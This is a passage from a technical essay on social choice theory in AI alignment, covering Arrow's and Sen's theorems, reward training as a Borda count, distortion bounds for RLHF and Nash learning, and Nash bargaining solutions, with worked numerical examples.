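| Lewd | Prude only | Lewd only | Neither |

"Prude only" and "neither" differ only in Prude's own assistant, so Prude's preference for "neither" rules out "Prude only". Likewise, Lewd's preference for "Lewd only" over "neither" rules out "neither". Both people prefer "Prude only" to "Lewd only", so the Pareto principle rules out "Lewd only", which leaves no option.

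Mishra (2023) applied both theorems to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. He concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI systems while respecting democratic norms, and from Sen's that a democratic method can't respect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator. He argued that aligning one system with everybody is therefore impossible, and recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups or tasks.

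The recommendation to disclose the rule is sensible, since the 23-voter example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. But Mishra's broader conclusions go beyond the theorems. The Borda and Copeland rules treat all annotators equally, which is a central democratic norm, and Arrow's theorem permits both, though each must violate one of his conditions. Sen's theorem allows a rule to protect everyone's personal choices if it gives up the Pareto principle. If Prude and Lewd each control their own assistant, the result is "Lewd only", which respects each person's right even though both would prefer "Prude only".

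Mishra's own example also does not produce a contradiction. One annotator ranks three outputs 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Output 2 satisfies all of Sen's conditions, because the second annotator is decisive between 2 and 3, and nobody has a right that excludes 2. The example would produce a contradiction if the second annotator ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3.

Building systems for smaller groups does not avoid the theorems either, because Sen's paradox needs only two people. Smaller groups can help if their members have similar preferences, because the combinations of preferences that cause the problems then don't arise.

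### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use rankings alone. A rule that adds up utilities can satisfy versions of all four conditions, because the totals for A and B don't depend on anyone's utility for C. But it requires comparing different people's utilities, and reported utilities are hard to check. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, observes that we can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but have no comparable test of how strongly they prefer it. He adds that people asked for utilities have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options.

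Maskin instead disputes the independence condition, whose main justification is that it prevents *spoilers*. In an example modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, 35% rank Kasich first and 25% rank Rubio first. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins even though the other 60% of voters all prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio splits their vote. Maskin argues that independence is stronger than it needs to be to prevent this, and that it prevents a rule from using evidence about how strongly people feel.

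The two annotators in the minority rank C between B and A, which suggests that they see a large gap between B and A. Suppose each person's utilities for the three responses are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The expected gap is then 1/4 between neighbours in a person's ranking and 1/2 between first and last. The three annotators in the majority therefore prefer A to B by an expected total of 3/4. The other two prefer B to A by an expected total of 1, so on this reasoning B deserves to win.

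Maskin's modified condition allows the collective ranking of x and y to depend on how many options each person places between them. He proved that, for a continuum of voters, the Borda rule is the only rule that meets this condition along with unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters and of options, and three technical requirements. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finite groups by adding an axiom. The other conditions matter, since Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that satisfy the modified condition but are far from Borda. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) shows that the modified condition leads to Borda when there are more than three candidates and finitely many voters. Holliday and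 Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken independence in another way and arrive at a different rule, so rejecting Arrow's condition doesn't settle which voting rule to use.

Maskin's argument also has a weakness when the options are a chatbot's responses. Ranking C between A and B is evidence of strong feeling only if C is a distinct option. If C is a slight rewording of B, people who prefer B to A will naturally put C between them, however little they care. Conitzer and colleagues expect such near-duplicates to be common among chatbot responses. Maskin also acknowledges that the Borda rule makes interpersonal comparisons of its own, because one person who ranks x two places above y cancels out two people who rank y one place above x.

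Another way around the theorem is to restrict the preferences people can have. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie on a scale and each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of people, majority voting on such preferences never produces a cycle and meets Arrow's other conditions. Our five annotators fit this pattern if the scale runs from A, with no discussion of drawbacks, through B to C. The ranking C, A, B doesn't fit because it puts the middle option last.

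The Borda rule satisfies independence on other restricted sets of rankings, which *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) characterises in general. One is the set of three rankings in the cycle, on which majority voting fails. Anyone who prefers B to A in that set must put C between them, so C's position adds no information. Our five annotators' rankings belong to both restricted sets. Majority voting meets Arrow's remaining conditions and picks A if we assume that all preferences are single-peaked, while the Borda rule meets them and picks B if we assume that people can hold only the rankings in the cycle. So restricting the rankings to avoid Arrow's theorem doesn't determine which response is fair.

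Lotteries are another way around the impossibility. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) observes that Arrow-style impossibility results rely on some form of transitivity, although the existence of a best lottery doesn't require it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to meet the main conditions of Arrow's theorem, once those conditions are adapted to lotteries. But a chatbot would then give different answers to the same question at random. And when there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives the minority no chance, so our two annotators would get A, their last choice, every time.

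### Whether the axioms are standards of a fair outcome

One candidate for Rawls's independent criterion is that the outcome should be the Condorcet winner if there is one. People can adopt this standard before a vote, and it doesn't depend on any particular voting rule. The Copeland rule, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries always meet it, so they are perfect procedures by this standard. However, it doesn't determine which outcome is fair when a majority cycle leaves no Condorcet winner.

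Maskin's argument suggests that the fair outcome is the one with the highest expected total utility, given the voters' rankings. If we assume random utilities, the Borda rule always meets this standard. The standard is more independent of the rule than defining the fair outcome as the one with the most Borda points, which merely restates the rule.

For our five annotators, the Condorcet standard permits only A and the expected-utility standard permits only B. If fairness requires meeting both standards, no outcome is fair, so no voting rule can choose one. Someone who thinks it unfair to give anyone their worst option would also choose B, while someone who thinks a majority's first choice should prevail would choose A, and neither would be making a mathematical mistake.

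Many axioms constrain how a voting rule behaves across different sets of ballots, rather than describing fair outcomes. *Anonymity*, for example, requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots, so we can't tell whether a rule is anonymous from its choice of response A in one case. Independence and non-dictatorship are also of this kind. Such axioms can support the claim that a vote was a fair pure procedure, but they don't supply an independent criterion for judging its outcome.

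The conflict between these axioms disappears when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only rule that treats voters equally, treats options equally and responds positively to a change in anyone's preference. But majority rule doesn't account for how much people care, and May's theorem doesn't address how the two options are chosen.

### Votes as evidence of a right answer

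Voting can also serve to find out what is true. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on *epistemic democracy*, which studies voting as a way of answering factual questions. The basic result is Condorcet's *jury theorem* of 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and an odd number n of people vote independently, each with the same probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

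P_n = Σ (n choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n. If p is more than 1/2 but less than 1, P_n rises towards 1 as voters are added. With p = 0.6, a majority of 5 people is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. If p = 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

On this reading, voting is an imperfect procedure, like a trial, because the majority of any finite number of fallible voters may be wrong. The theorem is also less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that votes are independent. Annotators with similar backgrounds may share the same mistaken belief, in which case a thousand of their votes provide little more evidence than one.

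When there are three options, the best rule depends on how reliable the voters are. Suppose A, B and C have a true ranking, with all six possible rankings equally likely beforehand. Each annotator judges each pair correctly with probability p, and starts again if their judgments form a cycle. Given our five annotators' rankings and p = 0.55, B, the Borda winner, has about a 44% chance of being the best response, and A, the Condorcet winner, has about 40%. With p = 0.65, A has about a 55% chance and B about 43%. The two are equally likely to be best at p ≈ 0.594, so the Borda winner is the better choice if annotators are only slightly better than chance, and the Condorcet winner is better if they are more reliable. In both examples, even the likelier response has a large chance of not being the best.

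Treating votes as evidence also weakens the case for giving everyone an equal vote. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a developer might give more weight to experienced annotators, or less to those who have influenced one another. Unequal weights could make sense when annotators check whether a response about Senegal reports the economic research accurately. Whether the response should also discuss harm to women is a different kind of question, and the jury theorem applies to it only if it has a right answer that doesn't depend on what the annotators want.

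## Voting carried out by model training: where the guarantees fail

Theorems about voting rules assume that someone applies the rule exactly, to full rankings of a fixed list of options. AI developers instead fit a reward model to a sample of comparisons, then train a chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Under ideal conditions, fitting the reward model is equivalent to applying a voting rule. Real training departs from those conditions in several ways, and the rule's guarantees don't always hold.

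### Reward training as a Borda count

Take one request and a finite list of responses. Suppose the developer knows exactly what share of annotators prefers each response to each other one, which would take unlimited data. Suppose also that the reward model can give every response any score, independently of the rest. The developer draws the two responses in each comparison at random, and d(y) is the probability of drawing response y. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, with a response counting as tied with itself. Standard training looks for the scores r that minimise the *Bradley–Terry loss*,

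L(r) = −Σ d(y) d(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) and the sum covers all ordered pairs. The loss is high when the scores make common preferences look unlikely.

At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives, for every y,

Σ d(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ d(z) P(y ≻ z),

where both sums run over z. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a randomly drawn response. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises. A response with a higher Borda score therefore gets a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

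Of the five annotators in the previous section, three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If the developer draws all three responses equally often, training scores B about 0.31 above A and C about 1.24 below A. These scores imply that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, but 60% actually do. More data wouldn't correct the error, because no set of scores fits all three pairs at once.

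The winner also depends on how often the developer draws each response. If A and B come up equally often, B scores higher than A only when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

According to Halpern and colleagues, developers in many deployments keep only the majority's pick for each pair before training. Every P(y ≻ z) then becomes 0 or 1. If all responses come up equally often, a response's Borda score now depends only on how many majority contests it wins, so the method follows the Copeland rule and A beats B. This filtering, which looks like data cleaning, has changed the winner. It also means that the loss keeps falling as the score of an unbeaten response grows, so the developer has to penalise large scores to keep them finite.

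The response with the highest score also needn't be the one the chatbot gives most often. In the ideal version of the second training stage, the chatbot gives response y with probability proportional to π(y)e^(k·r(y)), where π(y) is the original model's probability of giving y and k is the strength of the training. Suppose B is the Borda winner, and the original model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. With k = 1, the trained chatbot still gives A 58% of the time and B only 39%. With k = 5, it gives B 70% of the time. Training always increases the Borda winner's probability by the largest factor, but the result also depends on the original probabilities and k.

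### Near-duplicates

Suppose C is a slight rewording of B that all five annotators find a little worse, so their rankings are the same as before. When the list contains only A and B, training scores A about 0.41 above B. Adding C puts B 0.31 above A, although C is not a new answer to the user's question.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) defined a requirement that rules this out, called robustness to approximate clones. If someone adds a response close enough to an existing one, the two should get almost the same score and all other scores should barely change. They proved that standard reward training doesn't meet this requirement and proposed a fix.

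The repair, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats each response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other candidate. Training then multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of both responses, and adds a penalty on large scores. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the original, so the two together count for about as much as the original did alone.

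The theorem that supports the repair assumes that preferences change gradually across the space. Annotators should therefore split almost evenly between an original and a very close copy, but our five annotators all prefer B to C. If A has a weight of 1/2 and B and C have 1/4 each, B still wins, with a weighted Borda score of 0.575 to A's 0.55.

The weights do change the result in a milder case. Suppose that in a larger group, 60% again prefer A to both B and C and the other 40% prefer both B and C to A, but only 85% prefer B to C. Unweighted training puts B first, while weighted training puts A first. But the weighted result depends on how the developer measures similarity. A measure sensitive to formatting might place B and C far apart if one of them uses bullet points. All three would then get equal weights, and B would win again.

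So with this repair, someone must decide how to measure the distance between responses instead of which ones are duplicates. Stakeholders can disagree about that too. For example, two responses about polygyny might differ by one sentence on whether the wives consented, which some people would consider a detail and others the main point.

### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, which lets them score responses that nobody has compared but prevents them from scoring each response independently. This causes a worse problem than near-duplicates do. If each score could be set independently, training would follow the Borda rule, which satisfies the Pareto principle, so a response that everyone prefers would always get the higher reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in 2024 that this guarantee fails when the score is a weighted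 sum of fixed features. They showed that, under the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of others, training reverses a unanimous preference with some sets of responses and annotators.

Their construction needs only two features, which we can call length and politeness.

| Response | Length | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |

Two annotators judge a response by the sum of its length and politeness, so they rank the responses long, medium, short. A third wants responses to be as short as possible and ranks them in reverse. The annotators split two to one on every pair, and the best fit spaces the scores evenly, about 0.47 apart. The long response is one unit longer than the medium one and equally polite, so the weight on length must be about 0.47. The medium response is one unit longer and one unit more polite than the short one. Length accounts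 for the whole gap between their scores, so the weight on politeness is 0.

We now add a copy of each response. The copies of the long and medium responses are exact, but the copy of the short one is 0.01 shorter and 0.02 more polite. All three annotators prefer this copy to the original, the first two because it gains more politeness than it loses in length, and the third because it is shorter. The additions hardly change the reward model's weights, so politeness still has almost no effect on the score, and the copy scores below the original.

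The reward model could have matched the unanimous preference, for example with the first two annotators' own weights. Training produced other weights because the copy and the original differ so little that ranking them correctly barely reduces the loss, while the disputed comparisons involve larger differences and dominate the fit. The developer cannot detect the reversal from the loss. An and Du (2026) warn more generally in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that axioms built into training as soft constraints may fail silently.

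Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that using a more flexible reward model doesn't restore the guarantee. They found similar failures for scores given by polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, under suitable limits on the size of the network's parameters. Larger models require larger counterexamples (the one for polynomials of degree 2 uses eight responses), so a bigger model may fix a given failure without ruling out others. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks, including the transformers that chatbots use.

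These proofs show that failures exist but not how often they happen. Thousands of annotators will rarely be unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result mainly to written constitutions, treating each principle as a voter. With a handful of principles, unanimity is common, and when the unanimity guarantee fails, a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

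They also found conditions that restore the guarantee. Each comparison has a direction, the mix of features by which the two responses differ, and a length, the size of that difference. Suppose the score and every voter's preferences are weighted sums of the features, the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, and at least two voters want different things. Training then respects every unanimous preference, including those between responses that never appeared in the data.

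The proof relies on symmetry. When the comparisons are evenly spread and the overall size of the learned weights is fixed, each voter's part of the loss depends only on the angle between the learned weights and that voter's own. If the learned weights went against a direction that every voter favours, turning them towards that direction would bring them closer to every voter's weights and lower the total loss, so the original weights can't have been optimal.

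A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling each comparison before computing the loss. Even coverage is harder to achieve and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough. They also give an example in which coverage is even but the guarantee fails because length varies with direction, so equal lengths matter too.

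Even ideal data do not guarantee that training follows the majority. Even when some set of weights agrees with the majority on every comparison, training can settle on a different set. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If 51% of voters want one thing and 49% another, following the majority means adopting the first group's weights entirely, and a compromise may be better.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

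We can also ask how bad the outcome of training can be, rather than whether training respects an axiom exactly. Call a rule for how often the chatbot gives each response a policy. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means people may end up with half of it.

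Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated this for several training methods. They assume that every annotator's utilities u lie between 0 and 1, and that an annotator picks x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). Here η measures how sharp people's comparisons are. People often pick the response they like less if η is small, and almost never do if it is very large.

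Mistakes are useful in this model because they carry information about intensity. Someone who barely prefers x picks y almost half the time, while someone who strongly prefers x rarely does. As η grows, this information disappears. Because η is the same for everyone, the model also uses error rates to compare different people's utilities, so a careless annotator with strong views would look like someone who doesn't care much.

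Even with unlimited data, one comparison per person can fail to reveal which response is best. Suppose people would pick their worst response over their best 1% of the time, which makes η about 4.6. About 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 81% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every pair of responses then splits the population 50–50, so the comparisons don't show that the special response has an average utility of 0.187 and the others only 0.081. If there are many responses, no method can do much better than choosing one at random, which gives people less than half the average utility of the special response.

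Gölz and colleagues use populations of this kind to prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. For η = 4.6 it is about 2.34.

One method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves this bound. It skips the reward model and works directly with the shares of people who prefer one response to another. Training becomes a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. At the equilibrium, no policy beats the trained one on average. For a single request with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery, so with our five annotators the chatbot would always give A. For open-ended text, developers can only approach the equilibrium, by repeatedly training a model against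 its own earlier versions.

The proof takes a few lines. The curve σ is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4. Let ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η, which is its average slope between 0 and η. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv).

Let u be a person's utility for a response from the Nash policy and v the same person's utility for a response from the best possible policy. The Nash policy never loses on average, so the average of the left-hand side is at least 0. Let W and W* be the average utilities of the Nash policy and the best policy. Then W/4 ≥ ℓW*, so W*/W is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the bound above. For η = 4.6, the Nash policy achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

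RLHF does worse. The table gives its worst-case distortion for large η, both with and without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. When there is a penalty, RLHF is compared with the best policy that stays equally close to the original.

| Method | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about η and order η² | can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | about η/2 | about η/2 |

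The exponential loss comes from an example with three responses: one that is popular, one that is tolerable to most people, and one that appeals only to a tiny minority. The developer draws the popular response far more often than the others, so training scores the other two mainly by how they do against it. The minority's favourite occasionally wins such a comparison convincingly, which can give it a higher score than the tolerable response. If the original model almost never gives the popular response, the penalty prevents training from making it common. Training then selects the higher-scoring of the other two, which is the minority's favourite and is worthless to almost everyone else.

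If the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does better when the comparisons come from the original model's own responses, which would rule out the mismatch in this example.

Average utility can also conceal large losses for particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested Nash learning on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person and measured distortion separately in six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and expertise. In the worst-off group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, worse than the 1.12 from serving the four coffees at random. Nash learning raised average utility across the whole population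 but lowered it for several groups.

Their alternative learns a policy for each group and gives each person a mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to. It reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08, and in theory it achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound in every group at once. The study was exploratory, and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at some of the ratings. The method works only if the chatbot can treat people differently, so it can't help when stakeholders must share one specification.

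### Asking each person more than one question

Asking each annotator more than one question can remove these limits, which persist however many people give single comparisons. Suppose annotators split evenly between two responses. They might all be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer each response, and single answers look the same in both cases. Asking each person two related questions distinguishes the two cases, because people with strong views answer consistently and indifferent people don't.

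In the example with the 19% minority, suppose each person compares the special response with two others and makes any mistakes independently. The chance that someone picks the special response both times is 31%, compared with 25% for an ordinary response, so the data now distinguishes the two.

But two answers per person aren't enough to tell whether the special response stands out for a good reason. In the reverse population, 19% of people value the special response at 0 and all the others at 1, while 81% value it at 0.1 and the others at 0. Every combination of two answers is as common as before, but the special response is now the worst choice. A third question would help tell the populations apart, since people would pick the special response all three times 23% of the time in the first population and 19% in the second.

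Halpern and colleagues cite results in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full mix of preferences under further assumptions, such as that everyone's utilities are weighted sums of known features. They also mention other ways to learn how strong people's preferences are, such as asking them to pick the best of three responses or recording how long they take to answer.

Collecting more comparisons from each person helps only if the developer also changes the training method. RLHF and Nash learning use only the totals for each pair of responses and ignore which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues proved that their lower bound applies to both methods however many comparisons each person makes.

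### Certainty and sampling error

Rawls's second condition requires a procedure that is sure to meet the criterion. With exact preference shares and free scores, reward training is sure to give the highest score to the Borda winner, but choosing the Borda winner as the criterion does little more than restate the rule. Gölz and colleagues' result is more useful to someone who cares about total welfare. People can set its standard, at least 43% of the best possible average utility, before training and independently of it. If η is 4.6 for everyone and the developer finds the exact equilibrium, Nash learning is a perfect procedure relative to this standard. The standard is a weak test of fairness, though, because a policy can meet it and still leave some groups worse off than a random choice would.

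These results also require the developer to know the true preference shares, but real developers have only a sample, whose majority may differ from the true one. For Nash learning, Gölz and colleagues show that the effect of sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of annotators. With enough annotators, a developer can make a wrong outcome unlikely but can't rule it out.

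Adding more annotators also can't settle how a chatbot will respond to new requests. Gölz and colleagues analyse one request at a time and leave open how preferences carry over from one to another. A chatbot answers many requests that no annotator has seen, and none of these theorems guarantees a fair response to them.

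## Nash bargaining: a unique answer that depends on what happens without agreement

Each party to a bargain can refuse, unlike the losers of a vote, so an agreement has to give each of them at least as much as they would get if the talks failed. What each would get without an agreement is called the *disagreement point*. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) derives a single agreement between two parties from a few general assumptions. His solution takes account of how much people care, which rankings leave out, and doesn't require anyone to compare one person's gain with another's. But nobody can calculate it without first settling the disagreement point.

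### Two specifications and a lottery

Suppose two groups disagree about how a chatbot should handle contested topics. One specification gives group 1 a utility of 12 and group 2 a utility of 0, while another gives them 0 and 6. The developer can also choose between the specifications by lottery, or make the chatbot follow each one in some share of its conversations. Each group values a lottery at its average utility.

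A *bargaining problem* has two parts. The *feasible set* contains every pair of utilities (u₁, u₂) that the groups can reach, including by lottery. The disagreement point (d₁, d₂) is what they get without an agreement. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible pair that maximises the product of the gains,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

provided that neither group falls below its disagreement utility.

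If group 1's specification is chosen with probability p, the groups' expected utilities are 12p and 6(1 − p). When both would get 0 without an agreement, the product of their gains is 72p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, an even lottery that gives the groups (6, 3). Now suppose group 1 would get 4 without an agreement and group 2 would still get 0. The product becomes 6(12p − 4)(1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3. The groups now get (8, 2), although the specifications and how much each group values them have not changed.

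### Why the axioms lead to the product

Nash's solution is the only one that meets these four conditions:

- *Pareto efficiency*: no feasible outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same when the parties swap places, they get equal utilities.
- *Invariance to rescaling*: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility scale doesn't change which agreement is the solution.
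- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some options disappear but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.

The last condition shares its name with one of Arrow's, but Arrow's is about changes in people's rankings and Nash's is about removing options.

The proof that these conditions lead to the product starts by rescaling each group's utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that picked that point with a small probability and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1, which is the largest possible.

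Now suppose we enlarge the feasible set to include every pair of non-negative utilities with a total of 2 or less. This larger problem is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry together require the solution (1, 1). That point is still available when we remove the added points, so independence requires it to remain the solution. Invariance then lets us undo the rescaling, which takes (1, 1) back to the point with the largest product in the original problem.

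Invariance is also why the solution needs no interpersonal comparison. If we multiply group 2's utilities by ten, its favourite specification is worth 60 instead of 6. A rule that maximises total utility would then switch from group 1's specification to group 2's. The Nash product becomes ten times larger for every lottery, so the even lottery still has the largest product.

However, invariance also excludes information that may matter to fairness. Group 1 might care only about the chatbot's tone, while group 2 might depend on the chatbot for safe medical advice. The solution is still an even lottery as long as each group's utilities have the same proportions as before. Someone who thinks urgent needs should take priority has a reason to reject invariance.

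Attitudes to risk also affect the result. Suppose two groups are dividing 90 hours of engineers' time, and get nothing if they disagree. Group 1's utility is the number of hours it gets. Group 2's is the square root of the number of hours it gets, which makes it more reluctant to gamble. The product of their utilities is largest when group 1 gets 60 hours and group 2 gets 30. It's hard to see why greater caution should reduce a group's fair share, even if it may well weaken the group's bargaining position.

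Like cake-cutting, the Nash solution guarantees each party a minimum share. If lotteries over agreements are allowed, each of n parties gets at least 1/n of the largest gain it could have had from any agreement that left nobody below the disagreement point. If gains are rescaled so that everyone gains 1 at the solution, no feasible gains add up to more than n, so no party could have gained more than n without leaving another below the disagreement point. With two parties, each gets at least half of its largest possible gain, but the guarantee weakens as more parties join.

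### A better compromise and a rival solution

Suppose the developer finds a third specification that both groups value at 6. The feasible set now has corners (0, 0), (0, 6), (6, 6) and (12, 0), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The utilities add up to 12 everywhere on the edge between (6, 6) and (12, 0), so the product is largest at (6, 6). Group 2's utility has risen from 3 to 6, while group 1's is still 6.

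Independence helps explain this. If every option that gives group 1 more than 6 is removed, both groups can get 6 at once, the most either could get, so (6, 6) is the obvious choice. Independence requires the same choice when those options are restored. Group 1 could object that it gives up half of its best possible outcome of 12, while group 2 gives up nothing.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that there is also a unique solution if we keep efficiency, symmetry and invariance but replace independence with *monotonicity*. Roughly, monotonicity means that if group 2 can now get more than before at every level of utility group 1 might demand, group 2 should not end up worse off. Their solution is the efficient point at which every party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the example, the largest gains are 12 and 6,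 and the largest fraction both groups can get is two-thirds, so the solution is (8, 4).

Nash's solution can violate monotonicity. Suppose the compromise is worth (9, 4.5) instead of (6, 6), and Nash's solution selects it. The developer then finds a specification worth (12, 4.2). A lottery with a 75% chance of the new specification and a 25% chance of group 2's favourite would be worth (9, 4.65), so both groups could do at least as well as before. But Nash's solution selects (12, 4.2) because it has the largest product, and group 2 falls from 4.5 to 4.2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (9, 4.5) to about (9.2, 4.6), so both groups gain.

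The table compares these two solutions with the outcome with the largest total and with the *egalitarian* solution, which maximises the smallest gain and, in these examples, makes the gains equal. The egalitarian solution satisfies independence and monotonicity but not invariance, so it needs interpersonal comparisons.

| Options and disagreement point | Largest total | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
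|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two specifications, (0, 0) | (12, 0) | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Two specifications, (4, 0) | (12, 0) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | (6.7, 2.7) |
| With the (6, 6) compromise, (0, 0) | anything from (6, 6) to (12, 0) | (6, 6) | (8, 4) | (6, 6) |

In the last row, group 1 does better under Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms and group 2 does better under Nash's. If the groups choose axioms once they know the options, each has a reason to argue for the axioms that favor it.

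### Training a model on the Nash product

Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons before fitting a reward model. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, instead record which party (a person or a group) made each comparison. They learn a separate reward for each party, then choose the policy that maximises *Nash welfare*, the M-th root of the product of the M parties' average rewards.

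Their example has three responses. Half the population values A at 1, B at 1/2 and C at 0, and the other half has the reverse values. In the pooled data, the population splits evenly between the responses in every pair, so the data don't identify B as the compromise. With a separate reward for each half, multiplying the two halves' values gives Nash products of 0 for A, 1/4 for B and 0 for C, so B wins. Choosing between A and C by a fair coin flip would also give each half an average of 1/2, but the theory for this method covers only policies that give one fixed response to each request.

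Learning a separate reward for each party takes a lot of data, so Zhong and colleagues assume the parties' preferences share a structure. Each reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the text, plus a constant, and every party's weights combine the same r underlying patterns. The method estimates all the rewards together and finds a range of plausible weights for each party. It then scores each policy by its Nash welfare under the least favourable weights in those ranges, which discourages picking a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

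With probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash welfare of the chosen policy falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of comparisons from each party and C is larger when the data say little about the responses that the best policy would give. The middle term gets smaller as M grows because the parties share the cost of learning the common patterns. The policy is also approximately Pareto efficient.

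Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 24 simulated parties in three clusters. At every sample size, it came closer to the best Nash welfare than pooled reward models did, and the pooled models still fell well short with the most data. But the simulated parties fitted the method's assumptions, and the test involved choosing among nine actions rather than training a language model.

The data can't determine the constant in the rewards. Comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same number c to all of them changes no prediction. Nash welfare does change, because

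(a + c)(b + c) = ab + c(a + b) + c².

Suppose one response is worth (9, 1) to two parties and another is worth (4, 4), and the Nash objective adds a constant c to each value before multiplying. With c = 0, the second response has the larger product, 16 against 9. With c = 10, the first does, 209 against 196. As c grows, the Nash objective ranks responses more and more as a sum would. Zhong and colleagues require a constant large enough to make every possible reward positive, and acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies.

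A shared constant also reintroduces interpersonal comparisons of utility. With c = 3, the second response wins by 49 to 48, but if we double the first party's rewards and keep c fixed, the first response wins by 84 to 77. In the usual reward-model formula, larger differences in reward correspond to more consistent answers, so a party can gain influence by answering more consistently. Nash's own solution avoids this because it measures each party's gains from that party's disagreement utility, which is rescaled along with the party's other utilities.

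In a revised version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues describe a 2025 technique by Xiong and Singh that reduces the resources needed to optimise objectives like this one, and a 2026 extension of the method by Lee and others to users whose preferences vary with context. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Kleine Buening and others showing that methods of this kind, including Zhong and colleagues' own, are not necessarily strategyproof.

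### Whether people prefer the product or the sum

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgments of a good compromise follow the Nash product or the total. They asked participants to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals changed waiting times, travel times, the cost of a visit or years of life, and participants picked the "best compromise". In one scenario the proposals save the groups these amounts per visit:

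| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

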